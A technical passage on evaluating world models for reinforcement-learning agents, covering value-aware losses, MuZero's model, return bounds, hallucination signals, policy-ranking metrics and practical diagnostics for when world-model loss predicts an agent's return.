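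$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma(\hat Pv)(s,a)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma(Pv)(s,a)\big]\quad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi,\ v\in\mathcal V.$$

If the sets of policies and functions are small, many models qualify, including ones that ignore most of the image. If the sets contain every policy and every function, only the true dynamics qualify. A model's accuracy therefore depends on the policies and value functions it is meant to be used with. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that accuracy has no single definition.

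The best-known agent built on this idea is MuZero, which matched superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi without predicting any observations. In training, its model starts from a real state and follows the recorded actions for several steps in latent space. At each step, the loss compares three outputs with their targets:

- the predicted reward with the real reward
- the predicted value with the real rewards of the next few steps plus a later value estimate
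- the predicted policy with how often the agent's search tried each action

The reward part of the loss has an advantage over latent-prediction losses because shrinking the latents doesn't lower it. As Jiang points out, every model has to predict the same rewards, whatever its latent space looks like.

MuZero's results show that an agent can play very well with a model trained this way, but not that a lower loss among such models leads to better play.

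### Where value-aware losses prefer the wrong model

Recorded data contains only one outcome per transition, so in practice the loss uses samples instead of exact averages. The model draws one next state $\hat s'$, the data provides one real next state $s'$, and the loss is the squared difference between their values. On average, this equals

$$\big(\mathbb{E}[V(\hat s')]-\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}[V(\hat s')]+\mathrm{Var}[V(s')].$$

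The variance of the real outcomes is the same for every model, but the variance of the predictions isn't, so a model can lower the loss by being too certain. For the gate that opens with probability 0.7, with values of 1 and 0:

| Model's prediction | Exact value-aware error | Sampled loss | Sampled loss minus the model's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with probability 0.7 (true) | 0 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
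| Opens with probability 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Always opens | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Always the same state, worth 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The sampled loss is lower for a model in which the gate always opens than for one with the true probabilities. Voelcker and colleagues prove that this problem can affect a family of losses, including MuZero's, if the model's predictions are random. Their correction draws at least two samples from the model, estimates the variance of their values and subtracts it from the loss. The last column shows that the true probabilities then have the lowest loss again.

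A model that always predicts a single state worth 0.7 avoids the problem, because its predictions don't vary. Voelcker and colleagues prove that a deterministic model like this can get values right one step ahead even in a stochastic environment. In some of their experiments, however, stochastic models led to better performance.

MuZero's loss also trains the critic, and when the model samples its predictions, this can teach the critic wrong values even if the model is perfect. When the model samples an open gate but the real gate stayed shut, the loss pushes the value of "open" toward the value of "shut". A critic trained only on this loss would end up giving both states the average value of 0.7. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend a separate loss for the critic.

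Jiang gives an example in which a wrong model scores better than the true one but gets a policy's value wrong. The agent starts by entering room A or room C, each with probability 0.5. In room A, going left earns 1 and going right earns 0. In room C, the rewards are reversed. The wrong model always predicts a room B, where both actions earn 0.5. The data comes from random actions.

The true model draws its room independently of the real one, so it predicts the wrong reward half the time and has an expected loss of 1/2. The wrong model is always off by 0.5, so its loss is only 1/4. But a policy that looks at the room and picks the right action earns 1 in reality and only 0.5 in the wrong model. The loss doesn't reflect this difference because it is computed on recorded actions, while a real policy can react to the room it sees. Subtracting the variance of the predicted reward would only lower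 the true model's loss to 1/4, the same as the wrong model's.

Jiang's other example has no randomness. An agent goes left or right at each of $H$ steps, and only the last action matters, with left earning 1 and right earning 0. The wrong model keeps track of every action and predicts the correct reward for every sequence except going right every time, for which it predicts 100. If the actions in the data are random and there are 30 steps, that sequence turns up about once in a billion episodes, so in practice this model has the same reward loss as the true one. A planner that searched all the sequences would choose that one and earn 0.

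A loss on predicted states would expose the error the first time the agent goes right, because the model predicts the wrong next state. The detail that MuZero's loss leaves out can therefore help catch errors, even when the agent doesn't need it to act. These are worst cases, and Jiang cites work suggesting that the reward loss may be sound in linear control problems.

### How well MuZero's model evaluates new policies

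In *What Model Does MuZero Learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2024) trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then tested the agents in environments without randomness, comparing the total reward the model predicted for many action sequences with the real total.

For the agent's own policy, the model's errors were close to zero over short sequences and grew with length. The model predicted reward less accurately for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made large errors about the policies the same agents followed later. A planner using such a model may not identify a better policy until the agent has learned it some other way.

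To see how much the model contributes to planning, He and colleagues removed the value network from MuZero's search and estimated values from random rollouts in the model. The search normally favours actions to which the policy network gives high probability. Without this policy prior, search with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and in Cart Pole it worked to some extent but far less well than with the true dynamics. With the prior, search performed modestly better than the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but never better in Breakout.

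The guidance helps partly by keeping the search near familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. Search greatly improves the play of the complete agent, which includes a value network. So a MuZero agent can perform well even though its model evaluates unfamiliar policies poorly, and a low loss on the agent's own data doesn't rule out that weakness.

A critic can also help measure how much the model's errors reduce performance. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) does this for a language-model agent that plays games. At each step, a world model predicts what the agent would observe after each candidate action, and the agent takes the action whose predicted result the critic values most. The agent succeeds 66.4% of the time with predicted results and 70.4% with true results, so the model's errors lower the success rate by 4 percentage points. If the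 agent instead takes a majority vote among its candidates, it succeeds 56.9% of the time.

At least part of the four-point gap arises because the true results come with an updated list of available actions, which the world model doesn't predict. With the true observations and the old list, success is 65.3%, about the same as with the predictions. This kind of test needs an environment where researchers can try every candidate action from the same state. The world model also had an unusual advantage, since 44% of its training transitions came from actions the policy had not chosen.

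### A lower bound on return

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, propose a single objective for the model and the policy. It never exceeds the logarithm of the real expected return, so a high value guarantees a high return. For one step, with real probabilities $p$, model probabilities $q$ and positive rewards, it follows from the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

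$$\log\mathbb{E}_{p}[r]=\log\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\frac{p}{q}\,r\Big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\log r+\log\frac{p}{q}\Big].$$

The full objective adds up similar terms along trajectories that the policy generates in the model:

$$\log J(\pi)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{q,\pi}\sum_t\gamma^t\Big[(1-\gamma)\log r_t+\log\frac{p_t}{q_t}-(1-\gamma)\log(1-\gamma)\Big].$$

Here $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the probabilities of the transition at step $t$ in the real environment and in the model. The last term is a constant. The middle term lowers the score of transitions that are more likely in the model than in the real environment, so a policy gains little from exploiting them.

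Maximising this bound doesn't generally produce an accurate model. Suppose the fair gate gives a reward of 9 if it opens and 1 if it stays shut. The expected reward is 5, and its logarithm, 1.61, is the highest value the bound can take. A perfect model gives a bound of only 1.10, while a model that puts the chance of opening at 0.9 reaches 1.61. But the second model has a worse log-likelihood loss, 1.204 compared with 0.693. Eysenbach and colleagues show that the best model for their objective scales each trajectory's probability in proportion to its return. In environments without randomness, the best model is the true one.

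The real transition probability $p$ is unknown, so the method trains a classifier to distinguish real transitions from those generated by the model, which have probability $q$. If $C$ is the probability the classifier assigns to "real", then $C/(1-C)$ estimates $p/q$. The guarantee holds only if the classifier is optimal, and a classifier that misses the model's mistakes can push the return estimate above the real return.

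In small grid worlds, where Eysenbach and colleagues could calculate the return exactly, the bound held and maximising it produced good policies. In one test, they forced the model to make the same predictions within each 3×3 block of cells, so it was wrong near obstacles. The classifier term steered the policy around the obstacles, but without it the policy tried to go through a wall.

On simulated robots, the classifier term hurt performance because it discouraged exploration. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore kept the new objective for the model but trained the policy on ordinary rewards, so the guarantee no longer applies. This version performed about as well as a standard method with a maximum-likelihood model on three locomotion tasks, and better on four robot-hand tasks. On one of the hand tasks, they also tried the value-aware loss and a likelihood loss that gives more weight to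 valuable states, and both performed poorly.

These results support using the objective to train a model. The objective has a further weakness when used to choose between models, because the gap between the bound and the real return can differ between them, so the model with the higher bound may have the lower return.

The ratio $p/q$ can also correct the model's estimate of return. Wei and colleagues describe a method that multiplies the return of each imagined trajectory by the product of the ratios along it. With exact ratios, the average of these weighted returns is the real expected return. But the product varies enormously on long trajectories. After 50 steps, a ratio of 1.1 at every step gives a weight of 117, and a ratio of 0.9 gives 0.005, so a few trajectories can dominate the estimate.

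### Signals of missing coverage

A model often predicts badly where it has little data, and some signs of this are visible without knowing the true outcome. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model with 350 million parameters on images from 200 simulated control tasks and kept ten more tasks for testing. The model generates each next latent by starting from random noise and refining it in a few steps. They tested three signals, none of which needs labels or extra training:

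- Round-trip residual: decode the predicted latent $\hat z$ into an image, encode the image again, and measure how far the result is from $\hat z$. A latent that doesn't correspond to a familiar scene changes more.
- Flow instability: measure how much the predicted latent changes between the later refinement steps.
- Variance between seeds: repeat the prediction from different random noise and measure how much the results differ.

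All three rise when a lot is moving in the scene, so Hansen and Wang divide them by the typical change in the latents from one step to the next.

They compared the signals with rollout error on about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames. They measured rollout quality as the improvement in pixel accuracy, in decibels, over repeating the last frame. Each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with this improvement, so higher signals tended to accompany worse predictions. This is a strong result across many tasks, but it concerns the model's errors, not the agent's return.

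Hansen and Wang's fine-tuning experiment also lets us compare the signals with task performance. They fine-tuned the model on 50 trajectories per task from different sources, then used a planner on the ten unseen tasks. Scores run from 0 to 1, and random actions score 0.118.

| Data for fine-tuning | Rollout improvement (dB) | Round-trip residual | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −12.52 | 3.77 | 0.276 |
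| Robot doing nothing | 0.66 | 1.49 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 2.66 | 1.20 | 0.228 |
| Exploration guided by the residual | 3.00 | 1.14 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 2.84 | 1.13 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 3.89 | 1.00 | 0.362 |
| All of these | 4.02 | 0.98 | 0.390 |

Among the six fine-tuned models, those with lower residuals score at least as high on the tasks as those with higher residuals. But the model without fine-tuning has by far the worst predictions and the highest residual, and still scores higher than two of the fine-tuned models. Exploration data also led to slightly better rollouts than expert data but a lower task score. Hansen and Wang explain that a planner mostly needs accuracy in the narrow range of states that leads to the goal. With three episodes per task, the smaller differences in score may be due to chance.

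Another limitation of the variance between seeds is that it stays high for the fair gate however much data the model has seen, because a perfect generative model should produce an open gate from half the seeds and a shut one from the rest. The disagreement between Plan2Explore's networks, by contrast, shrinks as they all learn to predict the average outcome.

### Agreement on which policy is better

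To find the best of several robot policies, researchers can run each one in a world model and compare the predicted success rates. They check this method by also running the policies on real robots and measuring how well the two sets of results agree.

One measure is the Pearson correlation. For policies with real success rates $R_i$ and predicted rates $\hat R_i$, whose averages are $\bar R$ and $\bar{\hat R}$, it is

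$$\frac{\sum_i(R_i-\bar R)(\hat R_i-\bar{\hat R})}{\sqrt{\sum_i(R_i-\bar R)^2\,\sum_i(\hat R_i-\bar{\hat R})^2}} .$$

The Pearson correlation is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. The mean maximum rank violation uses only pairs of policies that the model ranks in the wrong order. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real success rate across the wrongly ordered pairs that include that policy, or 0 if there are none. The metric is the average of these values over all policies, so a perfect ranking scores 0.

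Suppose three policies really succeed 80%, 60% and 55% of the time, and we test two world models:

| World model | Predicted success rates | Pearson correlation | Mean maximum rank violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50%, 30%, 35% | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| Y | 35%, 30%, 50% | −0.45 | 0.18 |

Model X swaps the ranking of two almost equally good policies, which matters little, while Model Y ranks the best policy below the worst. Neither measure shows that X underestimates every policy by at least 20 points, because errors shared by all policies don't affect either one.

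*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, applies both measures to a video model fine-tuned to predict what a two-armed robot's cameras will see. The team compared eight versions of a policy on five tasks and ran more than 1,600 real trials. In the simulated trials, the policy reacted to the generated images for eight seconds, and people judged whether it had succeeded. The predicted success rates ranked the versions well and had a strong linear relationship with the real rates, but were lower.

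The team also tested one policy in scenes with new backgrounds, distracting objects and unfamiliar objects to handle. The correlation between predicted and real success across these conditions was 0.86, and the mean maximum rank violation was 0.06. The model correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would reduce success the most. Ranking policies on those objects was harder because they all did badly. With so few conditions or policies, one changed result can shift these measures considerably.

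Pixel error doesn't always reflect differences in how well world models evaluate policies. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) ran three robot policies on 17 tasks in five world models whose image encoders and decoders were trained differently. Another AI model judged success from the generated videos. The table shows pixel error on ordinary test data and the Pearson correlation between simulated and real success, with ten or two refinement steps per prediction.

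| Training of the encoder and decoder | Pixel error, 10 steps | Correlation, 10 steps | Pixel error, 2 steps | Correlation, 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 14.34 | 0.51 | 18.35 | 0.21 |
| No fine-tuning | 14.81 | 0.57 | 19.15 | 0.21 |
| Reconstruction, decoder sees a past frame | 14.00 | 0.49 | 16.99 | 0.15 |
| Same decoder, also recover the action | 13.07 | 0.57 | 13.44 | 0.51 |
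| Same decoder, also predict the next latent | 14.28 | 0.62 | 15.64 | 0.67 |

With ten steps, ordinary reconstruction and next-latent prediction have almost the same pixel error, but their correlations are 0.51 and 0.62. The difference between those correlations is about as large as its uncertainty. With two steps, the correlations are 0.21 and 0.67, and the choice of tasks can't explain a gap that large. The model with the lowest pixel error doesn't have the highest correlation at either setting. But Scardecchia and Yang trained only one copy of each model for this test, so some of the differences may come from the training run.

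Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) seem at first to reach a more favourable conclusion about image quality in *GigaWorld-1*. They collected 324,000 generated video segments from more than 100 teams in a public competition and joined them into complete robot episodes. People scored each episode from 0 to 3 for how well it matched the real one. Measures of visual fidelity had an average correlation of 0.78 with these scores, compared with 0.71 for measures of geometry and 0.59 for measures of meaning.

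However, the scores depend partly on how the video looks. An episode with the correct outcome gets 3 if it looks right and 2 if it has visible flaws. One with the wrong outcome gets 1 if the video looks stable and 0 if it falls apart. A model that always predicts the correct outcome but makes flawed videos averages 2, the same as a model that makes perfect-looking videos but gets only half the outcomes right. The second model predicts outcomes no better than chance if half the real episodes succeed. Some of the 0.78 must come from this overlap, and the figure doesn't show how well visual fidelity predicts the ranking of policies.

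Background consistency and pixel consistency correlated negatively with the scores (−0.45 and −0.42). Ma and colleagues explain that a video in which nothing moves does very well on both measures even though it doesn't respond to any action. They also found that several models produced plausible short clips but drifted badly over 40 seconds, so a test on short clips can miss the errors that change an episode's outcome.

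### When a policy trains against the model

A model that ranks existing policies correctly can still be unreliable for training a new one. The eight policies in the Veo study learned from recordings of real robots, so their training did not favor behavior that succeeds only in the video model. Some generated videos showed an object appearing from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. Such errors hardly affect a ranking if they are rare and about equally common for every policy. But a policy trained in the model could learn the movements that make the object appear, and earn a high predicted success rate without being able to do the task.

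The number of policies compared also matters. Eight policies form only 28 pairs, and an imperfect model can rank every pair correctly. Training compares far more policies and, like any search, tends to select those the model overrates. He and colleagues' results on MuZero are consistent with this, since models that were accurate for an agent's current policy were often wrong about its later ones.

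Yu and colleagues therefore ask for different evidence for different uses. If the model is for comparing existing policies, the ranking and the predicted success rates need to agree with reality. If it is for planning, its predictions also need to respond correctly to changes in the actions over long rollouts. For training policies, they recommend measuring how much the real performance improves and how far the model can be exploited. A simple version of the second measurement takes the policy $\hat\pi$ that training in the model produces and calculates

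$$\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi),$$

the predicted return minus the real one. A large gap is a sign of exploitation, but a small one doesn't prove that the model is useful, because a policy that learned nothing can have a small gap too. The improvement in real return settles that question, at the cost of running the new policy in the real environment.

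## How should world-model loss be used as a diagnostic?

World-model loss is available before anyone runs the agent, so it makes sense to examine it first. The steps below start with the checks that take the least work, because comparing two models' losses is pointless if a bug produced one of them.

### Check the number itself

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, a reproduction of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, shows that a logged loss can be misleading. In three of its four training runs, the validation loss fluctuated for ten epochs without a trend, which looked like a failure to learn. The training loss in the same log was flat or falling in every run, but nobody checked it for a week.

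The test that found the cause takes one fixed checkpoint and scores it on held-out clips and on training clips, each time with the network in evaluation mode and in training mode:

| Checkpoint | Held-out clips, evaluation mode | Held-out clips, training mode | Training clips, evaluation mode | Training clips, training mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data correction | 1.459 | 0.308 | 1.479 | 0.298 |
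| After the data correction | 4.603 | 0.015 | 4.553 | 0.015 |

The loss depends almost entirely on the mode. The same weights on the same held-out clips give a loss of 4.60 in one mode and 0.015 in the other. If the model had memorised its training data, the loss would instead be much lower on the training clips than on the held-out clips.

The cause was a batch normalisation layer, which rescales its inputs by their mean and variance. In training mode it uses the mean and variance of the current batch, and in evaluation mode it uses running averages stored during training. The stored variance was only 0.00019, so the layer divided by its square root, 0.014, and magnified any error in the stored mean 72 times. A stored mean that is off by 0.03 would shift the output by about 2.2, which adds about 4.7 to a squared error. Stored averages lag behind the current values while the weights are changing,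 so the fault was worst at high learning rates.

This also distorted the choice of checkpoint. In one run, a bug made the learning rate fall to almost zero and rise again. The training program saved the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss as the "best", and that checkpoint came from when the weights had nearly stopped changing and the stored averages had caught up. It had the best-calibrated statistics but was not necessarily the best model.

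The repair resets the stored averages, passes 100 to 200 batches of training data through the network in training mode, and stores the new averages, without changing the weights. This reduced the loss of 4.603 to 0.0086, which is below the training-mode value, probably because training mode also switches off random parts of the network. On a checkpoint without the fault, the repair changed the loss by less than 2%, from 0.1846 to 0.1811, but it changed the outcome of seven of the 50 planning episodes. Success rates therefore also need to be measured again after a repair.

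### Compare with trivial predictions

A loss of 0.3 means little unless one knows how hard the data is to predict. The usual baseline, often called persistence, is the error from assuming that nothing moves. Comparing against this baseline revealed a mistake in how the reproduction fed images to the released LeWorldModel. The model's error was 5.1 times the baseline with raw pixel values and 0.41 times the baseline with the pixel scaling used in its training. When a trained model's error is five times the baseline, there is almost certainly a bug in the pipeline around it.

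Researchers seldom report the baseline. *Persistence Floors* (2026) checked 20 recent world-model papers and found 14 that report a prediction score. Of these, eleven give no trivial baseline, two mention the problem without measuring a baseline, and one measures it. The paper that measures it forecasts forces on a robot. Its model scores 0.43 and 0.47 where persistence scores 0.23 and 0.31, so persistence alone achieves more than half of each score. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) recommends printing the baseline beside every prediction score, since it requires only one pass through the network and no training.

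Assuming constant velocity is a harder baseline to beat for objects that move steadily. Cheung and He use both baselines, with a skill score that is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that only matches the baseline. LeWorldModel scores above 0.87 on PushT and TwoRoom but −0.74 against constant velocity on Cube. They interpret the negative score as meaning that the model predicts worse than linear extrapolation.

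The paper's own figures suggest another reading of the negative score. Its errors in physical units come from a decoder trained to read the physical state from a latent. On Cube, the decoder's error is 0.2442 for the latent of the real next image and 0.2449 for the predicted latent, so the predictor adds only 0.3% of the total. The baselines start from the true state, so they have no decoding error. The negative score therefore shows that the decoder can't read the state from these latents, but it doesn't show how good the predictor is.

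The next check is to swap actions between transitions, so that the model receives the wrong ones, and measure how much its error grows. If the model ignores actions, which Nam and colleagues warn can happen with expert data, the error stays the same. For LeWorldModel, the error grew by a factor of 29.1 on PushT, 15.7 on TwoRoom and 2.1 on Cube. The factor for Cube is small mainly because the errors with correct and swapped actions both include decoding error. Without decoding error, Cube's error rises from 0.0007 to about 0.27.

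This test is easy to pass. Min and colleagues ran it on 20 combinations of model and task, and the error rose in every one. The smallest rise was 34%, for DreamerV3 on PushT, the model whose predicted differences between actions were the right size but mostly in the wrong direction. *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) points out that the test also can't show whether a model would make the same prediction if the same command came in a different format, because the test destroys information about the action.

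When the environment follows a known rule, one can also check the data against that rule. In TwoRoom, the distance the agent moves in five steps equals its speed times the sum of its five actions. The reproduction's first version gave the model only one of the five actions. The movement implied by that action was wrong by a median of 25.6 units, about twice the typical movement of 13.3, and the loss stayed near 0.30 from the first epoch on. After the reproduction supplied all five actions and corrected the scaling of images and actions, the held-out loss was 36 times lower. A flat loss that looks like irreducible noise can therefore come from missing inputs.

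### Score every model on the same data

Once the number is sound, it is worth computing it on several datasets:

- a fixed test set, the same for every model, with successful and failed episodes from as many parts of the environment as possible
- the replay buffer, along with some episodes of the same kind that the model didn't train on
- evaluation trajectories from each model's own agent

Only the fixed set allows a fair comparison between models, because the noise in it is the same for all of them. The other two help explain a result. If the loss is low on the buffer but high on held-out episodes of the same kind, the model has overfitted. If it is low on both but high on the evaluation trajectories, the agent is probably reaching novel states. A loss that is high everywhere suggests too little training, a lot of noise or a bug.

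The test environment can also be unfamiliar to the model. For three training runs, the TwoRoom reproduction tested its agents in a simplified 32-pixel copy of the environment that looked almost identical to the real one. In latent space, the copy's images were about 25 times farther from the training images than the training images were from each other, and the agents did worse than random actions. A separate test of whether the latents contained the agent's position gave nearly perfect results throughout because it used images from the real environment. The reproduction now measures this distance before every evaluation and reports no success rate if the distance is too large.

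### Split the loss

An average loss can hide large errors on rare events, so it helps to break the loss down by what the model predicts, by region, and by the events the task depends on.

For DreamerV3, plotting the image reconstruction, reward, continuation and divergence terms separately is useful because only the divergence terms measure how well the model forecasts its latents. For models that predict latents, Cheung and He's decoder separates the error already present in the encoder's latents from the error the predictor adds. The predictor accounts for nearly all of the error on TwoRoom but only about 22% on PushT. Further training on PushT cut the total error by 40% and the predictor's part by 62%, so the total understated the predictor's improvement.

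A lower total error can also hide an increase in the error specific to each action. In one of Min and colleagues' experiments on PushT, a change to the training objective lowered the total error 20 model steps ahead. The error shared by all actions fell by 0.046, while the action-specific error rose by 0.005. This may be uncommon, since it was the only one of 40 comparisons in which the total error and the relative action-specific error clearly moved in opposite directions.

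Regions can come from a simple grid, like the one Cheung and He laid over PushT. Events take more work because someone has to decide which moments matter, such as picking up a key or touching a block. Researchers should also report how many events the test set contains, because average error can be low even when a model never predicts them. In *Not All Errors Matter*, a network never learned to predict pickups but still had a low average error on the variable that records them. If a test set has only three pickups, researchers should collect more before drawing any conclusion.

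### The ratio of evaluation loss to buffer loss

Chen and colleagues turn the comparison between datasets into a single number:

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\text{loss on evaluation trajectories}}{\text{loss on trajectories in the buffer}}.$$

A ratio near 1 means that the model predicts the agent's current behaviour about as well as the data it trained on. A much higher ratio suggests that the agent is reaching states that the training data doesn't cover. Dividing by the buffer loss partly corrects for some tasks being harder to predict than others, which let Chen and colleagues use one threshold for all 31 tasks.

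They used the ratio to decide when a Passive agent, which otherwise learns from a fixed buffer, should collect its own data. Every 5,000 steps, the agent ran four test episodes. If the ratio was above 1.35, the agent collected 2,000 new steps with its current policy and added them to the buffer. On average, this added 5.67% to the original data. These agents did about as well as Passive agents that added 10% on a fixed schedule, which matched the Active agent. Adding only 1% on a fixed schedule made some agents unstable, with scores that rose after each batch of new data and fell again before the next.

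The amount of added data varied between tasks, from none on two of them to 20.3% on Reacher Hard from images. The exact threshold mattered less. In tests on three tasks, a threshold of 1.2 added about 10% without a clear gain in score, and a threshold of 2.0 made training less stable. A threshold of 1.65 used less data than 1.35 and did about as well, but Chen and colleagues chose 1.35 in case other tasks were harder.

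The test episodes reduce this saving. Over a million steps, checking every 5,000 steps means 200 checks and 800 test episodes. In the maze, where an episode lasts 500 steps, the tests take 400,000 steps in the real environment, about seven times the 57,000 that the scheme adds to the buffer on average. Chen and colleagues suggest checking less often and say that a measure without test episodes would be better. Adding the test episodes to the buffer would be an obvious improvement, since the agent has already run them. The label-free signals that Hansen and Wang tested might help decide when a check is worthwhile, though nobody has tried them in this scheme.

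Irreducible noise pulls the ratio toward 1, which can hide a large difference in model error. Suppose the model error is 0.1 on the buffer and 0.5 on the evaluation trajectories. If noise adds 0.1 to both, the ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3. If it adds 2, the ratio is 2.5/2.1, or about 1.19, and the scheme collects nothing even though the model error is still five times as high. The constant 1.1 that DreamerV3's divergence terms can contribute has the same effect. Conversely, if the model memorises its buffer, the denominator falls and the ratio rises without any change in the states the agent visits. Computing the denominator on held-out episodes from the same source avoids this.

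A more basic problem is that when the training data is broad, the ratio can be low even though the agent does badly. In the earlier two-model example, the model trained on exploration data has the same error everywhere, so its ratio is 1, yet its agent fails four times out of five. Resets can have a similar effect. Freeway, where some Passive agents failed with a low loss, is one of the two tasks on which the scheme never collected data. A high ratio is still a good reason to collect data.

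### Compare like with like

When models differ in several ways, loss and performance can correlate because something else affects both. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) gives a clear example. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations to imitate a person moving a ball into a basket with a robot arm. Because these are policies rather than world models, the error is in predicting the person's actions. Cowling measured this error on 25 held-out demonstrations and compared it with success in 930 real trials.

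For every kind of policy, a lower error went with more success. But more demonstrations lower the error and raise success, so Cowling also calculated what correlation the number of demonstrations would produce on its own, and what remained among policies trained on the same demonstrations:

| Policy | Correlation of error with success | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Correlation with the same demonstrations |
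|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, pauses removed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

"Pauses removed" means that Cowling cut the idle time before the person started to move. None of the correlations in the last column is statistically significant, so if you know how many demonstrations a policy learned from, its error adds nothing measurable to the forecast. Error may still matter, because lower error may be why more data helps. An effect would also be hard to detect, because policies trained on the same demonstrations differ little in error and most had only ten trials each, so their success rates are uncertain by about 15 points.

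The relationship reversed between kinds of policy. With 200 demonstrations, the correlation between error and success was +0.90, so policies with lower error mostly did worse. Diffusion Policy trained with the pauses had the lowest error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials. Cowling averaged the errors over different numbers of future steps, from 24 to 100, and this unfair comparison explains part of the reversal. But SmolVLA and π0.5 share a horizon and had almost equal errors (4.98 and 5.11), and they succeeded in 38% and 73% of trials.

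The difference is that SmolVLA often didn't move the arm at all. The held-out demonstrations don't include that failure, because the person always moved. When the arm did move, the two policies succeeded in 71% and 73% of trials. World-model loss has the same weakness whenever the test data leaves out the situations where the agent fails.

Some world models generate their output by gradually removing noise. The training loss of such models measures how well they remove noise at every level, and the final output can improve while that loss gets worse. In Cowling's results, the loss of Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, which generate actions this way, rose on held-out demonstrations to between two and five times its starting value, while the error of their actions stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Stopping at the lowest loss would have ended every run after a tenth of its training. For a world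 model of this kind, it is better to compare the generated predictions with what really happened.

A fair comparison therefore uses the same training data, number of updates and prediction horizon, and changes one thing at a time. If the change involves extra training, a second copy of the model should get the same amount of training without the change. This is how Cheung and He found that their new objective had brought no improvement. Each version also needs several training and planning seeds, because even an unchanged model's success rate can vary by many points.

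The performance test also has to be the same, because two papers that report "success on TwoRoom" may be measuring very different things. In the TwoRoom reproduction, the released LeWorldModel reached 84% of goals when each goal was a frame 25 steps later in a recorded episode. When the goal was the episode's original target, the same model reached 8% from the same 50 starting points, even with three times as many steps.

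### When the loss is enough

The loss alone is enough to reject a model without running the agent. Something is wrong if the model's predictions are worse than assuming no motion, if they don't change when the actions do, or if the loss suddenly diverges. Error on a fixed test set can also reveal missing coverage, if it is much higher in one part of the environment and the training data contains few steps from there.

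Overfitting is usually visible in the loss too. On two robot-arm tasks with joint readings, Chen and colleagues' Passive agents got worse in the second half of training as their evaluation loss rose. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the fixed buffer. Lu and colleagues found a milder case when they trained models three times longer on the same data: LeWorldModel's test error was slightly higher than after the shorter training. Across all their models, the longer training improved the choice of plan in only 6 of 18 configurations.

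A closed-loop test, in which the agent acts and responds to the results, is necessary for claiming that an agent has improved, choosing between checkpoints after the loss has levelled off, and comparing models with different designs. It is also necessary before using a model to train a new policy, because training will steer the policy toward model errors that don't show up on recorded data.

### Reading loss and return together

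In the table below, "low" and "high" loss are relative to the trivial baselines and a reference model on the same data, and return is relative to a reference agent on the same task.

| Loss | Return | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The model is accurate enough where the agent goes, or the task is easy | Try new goals or starting points if the model has to handle them |
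| Low | Low | The test data lacks the states where the agent fails; the model is wrong about a rare event or about differences between actions; the planner, critic or goal measure is at fault; the latents have collapsed | Score the agent's own trajectories, then run candidate plans in the simulator and rank them by their real outcomes |
| High | High | Noise, errors about irrelevant details, a policy that recovers from mistakes, or a faulty measurement | Check both network modes, then split the loss by component |
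| High | Low | A bug in the inputs, too little training or missing coverage; a bad policy may also be leading the agent into novel states | Compare with the trivial baselines, then add data from the states with high loss and see whether return improves |

Ranking plans by their real outcomes helps show whether a low return comes from the model's predictions or from the planning objective. Lu and colleagues call a bad choice a prediction failure if the planner would have chosen well with perfect predictions, and an objective failure if it would still have chosen badly. Before further training, prediction failures occurred in 28% to 94% of states, depending on the model and task, and objective failures in at most 20%. Min and colleagues' results for LeWorldModel on Reacher fit this pattern. Scoring plans by real instead of predicted outcomes raised the rank correlation between a plan's score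 and its true result from 0.46 to 0.98.

The two studies use different tests, which may explain why they seem to disagree on Cube, where Min and colleagues found the plan scores almost useless even with real outcomes. Lu and colleagues check only whether the top-ranked plan is close to the best, while Min and colleagues look at the whole ranking and the top 30. It is safest to test what the planner uses, which for the cross-entropy method is the group of top-scoring plans.

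The simulated plans also provide a better measure of progress than prediction error. For each state, Lu and colleagues calculate the correlation $\rho$ between the plans' predicted and real scores. If $\rho$ is positive, $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ is the part of the real scores that no rescaling of the predictions can explain. Reductions in this quantity had a rank correlation of 0.82 with improvements in plan choice on separate test states, compared with 0.61 for reductions in prediction error.

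In an invented example from the maze, a team trains an old and a new design on the same data for the same time, with three seeds and 300 test episodes each. Both designs pass the check of network modes. The team reports errors as fractions of the no-motion error on the fixed test set.

| Measurement | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in error with shuffled actions | 12× | 15× |
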